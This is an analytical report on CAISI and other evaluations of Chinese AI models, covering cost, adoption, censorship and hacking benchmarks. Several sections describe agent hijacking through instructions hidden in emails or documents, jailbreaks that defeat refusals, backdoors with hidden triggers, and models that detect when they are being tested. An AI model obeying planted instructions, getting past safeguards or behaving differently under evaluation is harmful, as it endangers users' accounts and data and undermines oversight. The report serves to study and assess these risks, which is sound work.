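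So GPT-5-mini could have been cheaper on long written answers only if it used fewer tokens. TechRepublic says the 35% figure accounts for retries and tool calls, and it attributes the extra cost partly to DeepSeek's slower responses and shorter memory. A shorter memory could force a model to repeat work, but slow responses alone don't raise the cost when usage is billed by the token.

### What the cost finding leaves out

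NIST announced that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but the evidence only compares DeepSeek V3.1 with GPT-5-mini. If CAISI had chosen GPT-5 instead, V3.1 would probably have been cheaper, because GPT-5 would have had to use less than half as many tokens per task to match its cost. GPT-5-mini was still a sensible choice, because a buyer who can get similar results from a small model has no reason to pay for a large one. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI explained the pairing and acknowledged its limits.

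Hartford is therefore wrong to say that CAISI provided no methodology for the cost result. He also describes the result as cost per token, but CAISI measured cost per task.

If CAISI used only tasks that both models solved, as it did in 2026, the 35% figure leaves out what customers pay for failed attempts. Including those costs would not obviously help DeepSeek, because TechRepublic reports that GPT-5-mini matched or beat V3.1 on performance.

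A more serious omission is that the 35% figure doesn't account for the cost of running the model on one's own server, which matters to the people most likely to want open weights. CAISI ran V3.1 on machines it controlled but priced the work as though it had paid DeepSeek for each token. A ministry with its own server pays for processors, electricity and staff instead of tokens. Each task may be cheap if the server is busy all day, but may cost far more than it would with GPT-5-mini if the server sits idle most of the week.

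Prices also changed quickly. *QSTRBench* lists V3.2, DeepSeek's December 2025 model, at $0.25 for input and $0.40 for output. At those prices, the program repair in the example would cost 5.4 cents, compared with 7.0 cents for GPT-5-mini. In 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American reference model on most benchmarks.

### What the download figures count

CAISI also measured the adoption of Chinese models and found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost eleven times their earlier level. Crypto News Navigator reports that the figure refers to downloads from Hugging Face, and that downloads of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose by 135%. Comparing growth rates favours DeepSeek, which started from a low base because it was little known before R1 came out that January. The two percentages do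 not show which company had more downloads in total.

Comparisons of DeepSeek's popularity with that of American open models give mixed results. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies hosting various models. TechRepublic says this was about 25% more than CAISI's baseline American open-weight model received in its first month. But CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking implies that gpt-oss was downloaded more than R1. A month after release, Kimi had about 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, but less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss must have had roughly twice R1's downloads or more. Both results can be true because they concern different DeepSeek models and different kinds of use.

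Developers were also building on Chinese models. Daily Security Review says that, by some measures, public sites hosted more modified versions of PRC models than of models from the major American providers combined. This shows that programmers find the PRC models useful to build on, but not how many people use the modified versions, because anyone can upload one that nobody runs.

Download counts have the same weakness. One company can download V3.1 once and serve thousands of employees, while an automated system may download the same file every night for a single developer. Someone may also download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it. The count excludes use through DeepSeek's app, and it doesn't show whether a downloaded model runs on a student's laptop or in a bank's customer service system.

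Hartford's sharpest objection is that CAISI counted downloads while warning of risks to national security, even though a model run on one's own machine sends nothing to China. He is right about confidentiality, and the same is true of OpenRouter queries answered by a host outside China. But CAISI also based its warning on weaknesses in the weights themselves, including that the models were much more susceptible to agent hijacking than American ones. The harm these weaknesses could do depends on how many copies have access to email, files or passwords, which download counts don't measure.

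## How insecure and how censored did CAISI find DeepSeek?

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much easier for an outsider to turn against their users than the leading American models were. This is dangerous when a model has access to email or passwords. DeepSeek's models also stopped refusing harmful requests when testers used a common jailbreak, and they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did, though still in a small share of answers. The results show that the models have weak safeguards and that there is censorship in their weights, but not that DeepSeek designed them to harm users. CAISI reported no backdoor.

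### Agent hijacking

In a hijacking test, CAISI gives an agent an ordinary job and plants a hostile instruction in the material the agent has to read. NIST described this design in an early 2025 post. The agent works in a simulated environment with simulated tools, and CAISI counts it as hijacked if it completes the planted task. An agent that forwarded the rival bids in the Tokyo ministry's tender file would count as hijacked even if it also wrote a perfect summary. CAISI started from AgentDojo, an existing framework with four such environments, and added its own scenarios and attacks.

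In simulations run for the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American frontier models GPT-5 and Opus 4. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the gap would have been wider with R1 or V3.1.

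NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the two rates or the number of attempts, but press accounts of the full report give rates for particular attacks. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

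These rates are more useful than the ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a ministry deciding whether to connect a model to its email would want to know which. If CAISI averaged the rates before dividing them, the American average could have been anything up to about 8%, because R1-0528 cannot have failed more than 100% of the time.

A ratio is also unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. Suppose the login-code test had consisted of 100 attempts on each side, with 37 succeeding against R1 and four against the American models. The ratio would be about nine. If two fewer attempts had succeeded against the American models, it would be above 18, and if two more had, it would be about six. The gap would only change from 33 percentage points to 35 or 31. No ratio can be calculated for the phishing test, because the American rate was zero. The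 gaps of 33 and 48 points are therefore better evidence than the twelvefold figure, and both are large.

A low success rate for attacks does not make an agent safe, because an attacker can try again. For this reason, NIST's earlier post recommended examining results task by task and over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 25 attempts would give an attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At 37%, five attempts would give a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores an instruction once will often ignore it again. Even so, a ministry that connected GPT-5 to its email would need to limit what the agent could do.

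For a ministry that needs open weights, the relevant comparison is again with gpt-oss. CAISI found that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so it may have been no more robust than R1-0528. The ministry therefore can't infer much from the twelvefold gap about how much safer it would be if it replaced R1-0528 with gpt-oss.

### Jailbreaking

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. It applied a well-known jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests in fields including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST published both rates this time, but its announcement did not give the number of requests. Chance could not explain the 86-point gap unless the sample was tiny.

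TechRepublic gives slightly different figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range excludes 94%, so these figures must cover a different selection of models or requests, but the gap is about as wide.

The percentages count answers and do not measure how much those answers would help a criminal. DeepSeek's models were well behind GPT-5 at hacking, so their advice on an attack may be less useful than GPT-5's would be if it agreed to help. A different technique could also produce a different ranking.

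*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) later found large differences between DeepSeek's own models. When testers asked directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time, and a variant called V3.2-Speciale did so 11.7% of the time. With jailbreaks, the rates rose to 9.6% and 45.3%. V3.2's 9.6% is close to the 8% that CAISI found for American models, but the two tests used different requests and attacks, so the figures do not show that DeepSeek had caught up.

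An average can also hide one attack that works very well. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that a jailbreak for V3.2, already described on social media, still worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. DeepSeek had apparently not fixed the weakness.

### What refusals are worth in an open-weight model

Even robust safeguards on an open-weight model "can be circumvented when self-hosted", as CAISI acknowledged in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

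So the 94% matters most when the attacker does not control the model. If a bank uses R1-0528 for its customer chat, customers can type anything but cannot retrain the model. The bank would need its own filters, because the model's refusals would stop very few people who knew the technique. With GPT-5 or Opus 4, far fewer such requests would get through.

A model's refusals only inconvenience a criminal who has downloaded its weights, and its capabilities matter more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harmful use and then measured what it could do. The altered model scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, across the company's internal tests. On tests of biological risk, it matched or slightly beat the best existing open-weight models. The comparison included R1-0528 and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

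OpenAI was judging its own product and had an interest in finding that the release added little risk. But its method suits open weights better than counting refusals does. Gpt-oss and its Chinese rivals scored similarly in OpenAI's biology tests, but far apart in CAISI's jailbreaking test.

In CAISI's test, gpt-oss helped with only a minority of the malicious requests, while the DeepSeek models helped with most. Hartford calls the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Both can be right, because a model may resist one known technique but fail against a persistent attacker. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested a version of the smaller gpt-oss model with extra safety training. Cisco's attacks succeeded 18% of the time in a single message and 92% over a longer conversation. CAISI's result therefore shows only that gpt-oss resisted a common jailbreaking method better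 than the DeepSeek models did.

### What "four times as many" means

For the censorship test, CAISI used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. It paired the questions with "narrative flags", which mark official Chinese positions an answer might repeat. The CCP alignment score counts these talking points.

If a question about the Senkaku Islands had four flags and a model's answer agreed with only one of them, that the islands have always been Chinese, the model would score 25% on that question. CAISI would then average this score with the model's scores on the other questions.

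NIST said DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic reports a rate for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. If those percentages are shares of 190 answers, V3.1 repeated a misleading narrative in about ten answers in English and 23 in Chinese, compared with four to six for an American model.

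The fourfold figure therefore fits V3.1's Chinese answers, at 12% against 3%. In English, its rate was about double, a difference of perhaps five answers. NIST's figure covers DeepSeek's models together, so R1 and R1-0528 may have had higher rates than V3.1.

NIST did not say in its announcement who wrote the flags or who judged the narratives to be inaccurate. Official positions range from false statements of fact to opinions and legal claims. For example, it is true that China claims the Senkakus, disputed that it has always owned them, and a matter of opinion that it ought to own them. If many of the flags contain disputed claims, the score would measure political disagreement as well as error. The score would be easier to trust if CAISI let historians of China from outside government check the flags and judge a sample of answers.

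The scores also depend on the choice of questions. NIST later enlarged the question set, and on the larger set R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese. NIST warned that scores from the two sets are not directly comparable.

The score may also miss some censorship, because a model that refuses to answer agrees with no talking points, and by the definition alone that would count in its favour. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which compares three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics, reports that DeepSeek refused most often. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers, some entirely misleading. DeepSeek could therefore score better than Qwen on CAISI's measure even if it gave users less information.

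An answer can also mislead by omission. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked R1 in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. It reports that the answer focused on how quickly the government had sent emergency services, much as state media had done at the time. Each sentence in such an answer could be true, and a flag would catch it only if the person who wrote the flag had anticipated that way of avoiding the question.

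### What other political tests found

Independent studies support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek repeats or accepts more of Beijing's claims than American models do. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) summarises a study by Stanford and Princeton researchers, who put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models and repeated the experiment more than 100 times. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, while no American model exceeded 10%. The ratio between them is smaller than in CAISI's results, but repeating the experiment makes it less likely that a few odd answers produced the gap.

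The evidence on language is less consistent. V3.1 agreed with party narratives more than twice as often in Chinese as in English, but *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had a similar result. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, report that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when prompted in English and Chinese.

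The audit's 60% is much higher than CAISI's 12% partly because NewsGuard checked whether chatbots would correct false claims that Beijing promotes, while CAISI asked open questions that a model could answer innocuously. NewsGuard also tested finished chatbots, whose makers can add filters or web searches, whereas CAISI ran the weights alone. The two figures are compatible, but neither measures how often DeepSeek spreads propaganda in general.

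Language also affects models from outside China. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims, which they repeated 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Meta's chatbot had the largest gap, at 10% and 25%. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the audit, had the fourth largest. NewsGuard attributed the difference to Mandarin websites, which carry much Chinese state content. With only ten claims, the ranking of individual chatbots is not very reliable, but the pattern fits other research. A study in *Nature* found evidence that text from Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

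The American Security Project, a research group in Washington, found Chinese Communist Party framing in answers from several American chatbots as well as DeepSeek. iHLS's *AI Models Unintentionally Amplify Chinese State Narratives, New Report Finds* describes this as unintentional. If state media can influence an American model without its maker intending it, state media could also account for some of DeepSeek's score.

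DeepSeek's answers can also favour Beijing on subjects outside China. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek was vague about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and added, unprompted, a line about China's support for peace.

DeepSeek differs less from its rivals in its advice on military crises. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gave DeepSeek-V3 over 400 scenarios and asked what a country should do. DeepSeek gave more aggressive advice than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet, but so did Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta. Every model recommended tougher action to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. *Hawkish AI?* presents DeepSeek's aggressiveness as a tendency it shares with other Chinese models, but Gemini and Llama, which are American,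 showed it too.

### Weak safeguards or hostile design?

Hartford attributes the jailbreaking result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training than its American rivals. This fits the company's account of how it trained R1, in which it used helpfulness and harmlessness scores only briefly, near the end. The variation among DeepSeek's models also fits, because a company that wanted its models to be easy to misuse would have had little reason to make V3.2 so much more resistant than V3.2-Speciale.

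TechRepublic reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University have produced a hardened version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. That is the developer's own claim, but the project suggests that a Chinese company also saw R1's weakness as a fault to repair. A model that obeys hidden instructions is as dangerous to Chinese companies as to American ones, because any criminal can exploit it.

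Hartford also says that open models generally have fewer layers of safety than closed ones. This probably doesn't fully explain CAISI's jailbreaking result, because gpt-oss is open and did much better. It remains a plausible explanation for the hijacking result, where gpt-oss may have done no better than the best DeepSeek model. One American open model is too few to settle the question. Hartford would also have liked a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. This could show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses are normal for a young developer, though it would not help anyone choosing a model in 2025.

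None of this makes the weaknesses less serious for a user. The hidden text in a bidder's tender documents works equally well whether DeepSeek was careless, short of money or malicious. Hartford and CAISI agree on much of the remedy. He advises developers to test any model and to screen its input and output with a second one. Daily Security Review says CAISI's report recommends robust guards while a model is running.

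In 2023, China's government ordered AI companies to teach their models "core socialist values", according to The Washington Times (2025), so weak training does not explain the censorship. The newspaper also reports that in January 2025 the security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and found that party policy affected even the open-source model. CAISI's test supports this finding because it used the model's weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have produced the answers.

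Hartford responds that a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese views, and the studies of American models show that data does have an effect. But *Inside the Black Box* treats the persistence of censorship in English as a sign that there was also deliberate intervention. DeepSeek's controls also became stricter over time. China Media Project (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled release up to then. Such a change within a few months looks more like a decision than an unintended effect of the data.

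The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had gone further that April, saying that DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The evidence for legal pressure is good. "Covertly" fits the answers that present official positions as neutral fact, but not the open refusals. The tests cannot show whether DeepSeek meant to influence foreigners or released abroad the same weights it had made to satisfy the authorities at home, though users abroad get the same answers either way.

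CAISI's wording was more cautious than the politicians'. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk, the report states that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it does not claim that any model is superior.

A backdoor would be much stronger evidence of hostile intent. It is a hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model to appear only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A model with a backdoor might write secure code for most customers and insecure code for one. Hartford says CAISI's report contains no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft by DeepSeek's models, and NIST's announcement mentions none. But the tests NIST announced measured how models responded to attacks and questions that CAISI had chosen, so they would have exposed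 a hidden trigger only by luck.

Hartford invites readers to run the weights at home and watch their network traffic, which he says will show that the model sends nothing. This is a fair test of whether the model contacts China by itself. It cannot detect a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until something triggers it. Hartford concludes that there is no backdoor, but neither his test nor CAISI's can establish that.

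## What have CAISI's later tests of Chinese models found?

Between December 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published assessments of five more Chinese models. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking. But V4 Pro usually cost less than an American model of similar ability, and GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. The eight-month figure depends heavily on which tests CAISI counts. The safety results have also become harder to trust, because Chinese models now often detect when someone is testing them.

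### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month on eight of the benchmarks it had used for DeepSeek. CAISI judged it the most capable PRC model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, but the benchmark has only 15 tasks, so the difference is about two tasks. The models tied at 40% on Cybench, and Kimi led by only about a point on SWE-bench Verified.

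On the SMT 2025 mathematics test, Kimi scored highest of the models compared, with 93.1% against 91.8% for GPT-5. The test has 58 problems, so Kimi's lead over GPT-5 is less than one problem.

CAISI also asked Kimi a larger set of political questions in four languages. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, as much as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing it only in English could easily make it seem hardly censored. CAISI did not test Japanese, so Japanese officials would have to do that themselves.

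### DeepSeek V4 Pro

When CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, it replaced several of the old benchmarks with harder ones. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a version that few outsiders have seen. The scores are percentages.

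| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
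| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It trailed GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the table, by more than 30 points on the hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning tests. As in 2025, the Chinese model did better on exam questions than on long practical tasks, although it was now only seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified.

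### From scores to months

To combine these results into one number, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta), and the probability that the model solves the task is

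p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best explained the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five fields.

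Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty (δ) cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability (θ). CAISI converts that difference into points. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, and a 200-point lead means about three times.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). The difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 61% of the time. GPT-5.5's rate would be 93% on a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, and 99% on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

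Finally, CAISI finds an American model with a similar score and compares release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's leading models and found the American line roughly eight months ahead.

### How firm are the eight months?

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a statistical margin of error of 28 points either way, which equals about two weeks of progress at OpenAI's pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's best score rose roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month.

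The choice of tests matters far more. CAISI's estimate differs from DeepSeek's mainly because the two cover different tasks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI had reason to prefer its own figure. It had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to publish, and DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions in the private tests. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so it is unlikely to have run the model badly.

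Committing to tests in advance prevents cherry-picking but doesn't make them representative. CAISI's method reduces each model to a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can score the same as one that is mediocre at both. This hides a lot of variation in V4 Pro's results. It was ahead of a two-month-old American model in mathematics but 17 points behind it in abstract reasoning. A university choosing a model for its mathematicians would learn little from the average lag of eight months.

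The factor of 14 does not show this variation either. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's on CTF-Archive-Diamond as a whole, and only 1.3 times on FrontierScience. Some of the drop from 14 is expected, because every benchmark contains tasks so easy or so hard that both models do equally well, but the underlying gap also differs between fields.

The evidence is also limited in two of the five fields. The hacking score comes from a single benchmark, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of that benchmark's puzzles and used its statistical model to estimate the results on the rest. In mathematics, all four models scored at least 90%, so the tests showed little difference between them.

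Finally, CAISI measured the lag using public release dates. If an American company withholds its best model for six months, the measured lag shrinks even though the company's actual lead is unchanged. The eight-month figure is therefore a better measure of the gap in what customers could use than in what laboratories could build.

### Where V4 Pro came out cheaper

In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a small OpenAI model. In a similar comparison in 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's conditions for the comparison, and it was slightly less capable than V4 Pro, scoring 749 points. CAISI left out two benchmarks for technical reasons.

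The result varied because the gap between the two models' published prices depended on the type of token. Per million tokens, V4 Pro cost $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input (text already stored on its servers) and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input but about a fifth as much for cached input.

Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of new material, rereads its growing conversation for a total of five million cached tokens, and writes 50,000 tokens. The job would cost 59 cents with V4 Pro and 75 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A single request for a 5,000-token summary of a 200,000-token document would cost 37 cents with V4 Pro and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. The token counts are invented, but they show that V4 Pro's pricing suits long agent work better than single questions about long documents.

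The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a much larger saving in hacking tests. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. CAISI's comparison is a stricter test of V4 Pro's savings because it used a small model, while Opus 4.5 is large and expensive.

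### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

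At least part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from a change in CAISI's calculation, which no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro in software, science and mathematics, and slightly worse on PortBench. Its only sizeable lead was in hacking, where it scored 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond against V4 Pro's estimated 32%.

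Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the private test. Here too, Z.ai's claim held up better on public benchmarks than on questions the company could not have seen. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so CAISI had not set out to make the model look weak.

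GLM-5.2's hijacking results were the best CAISI had reported for a Chinese model. CAISI hid hostile instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries or documents. It tried 31 publicly available attacks and, for each model, used the ones that had worked best in a trial round. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. A ministry in Tokyo that connected the model to its email would be much better protected against hidden instructions in a bidder's documents than with R1.

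That protection may not extend to a determined attacker. Z.ai could have read the public attacks and trained the model to ignore them. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that writes an attack, revises it based on the result and tries again. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test was narrower, covering only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, but it is better evidence about new attacks.

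Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how CAISI worded the request. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. Public jailbreaks did little to get around these refusals and often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose, it never refused.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counted against the model as much as a dangerous one.

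In these comparisons, CAISI ran the American models with their makers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, as a user would get it by downloading the weights. The filters may therefore explain part of the gap in biology. For the hacking tests, CAISI used American models with those filters switched off. The public cannot buy the models in that form, so GLM-5.2 is closer to the leading American models in the hacking help it gives an ordinary criminal than the scores suggest.

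### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's next two assessments tested hacking with ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model receives a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns up to 16 "flags" per flaw, ranging from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any instructions the attacker chooses.

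Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the model was significantly below the strongest American models in cyberattack ability. Kimi K3 collected 32.2% of the flags, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026). It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

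The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. But the simulation had no defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and always contained a way to complete the attack.

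They called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, and a model's score on that benchmark can vary. Two weeks before the joint report, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, three points lower than in the joint report.

GLM-5.3 followed within a month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

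CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee attributed this finding about Zhipu's newest model to NIST. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai reported a lower score of about 8.7 (54%). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which probably explains much of the difference.

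The best open-weight score on this benchmark had therefore risen from under 25% to over 50% in one summer, whichever figure one uses. The exact numbers depend on the setup, and a low score can mean that the tester failed to bring out a model's full ability. Japan AISI first scored GLM-5.3 at 0.61 out of 16, then corrected how its test software handled the model's reasoning and got 8.34.

Irregular, an AI security company, also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while all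 of them failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the techniques, so the contrast deserves some caution. But Anthropic also found that the model builds complete attacks by itself, which agrees with CAISI's and Japan AISI's scores.

### How long is the lag in hacking?

The House committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. It relied on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 builds attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. CAISI's scores are consistent with that finding. Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the ExploitBench flags in CAISI's July tests, and GLM-5.3 captured about 61%, though CAISI may not have counted attempts the same way for both. These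 results suggest that a Chinese model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks by August, four months after Anthropic announced it.

Broader measures show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index, and its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. UK AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Like CAISI, it found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on the longer simulated attack GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI said its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly.

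So the committee is right about building attacks on known flaws, but the evidence is weaker for hacking as a whole. Its claim also depends on what "safely" means. UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before criminals can download similar models. Whether six months is safe depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs. A bank that takes a year would be exposed even with an eight-month lag.

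### What CAISI measured, and what it dropped

CAISI has never repeated the full range of its first DeepSeek report.

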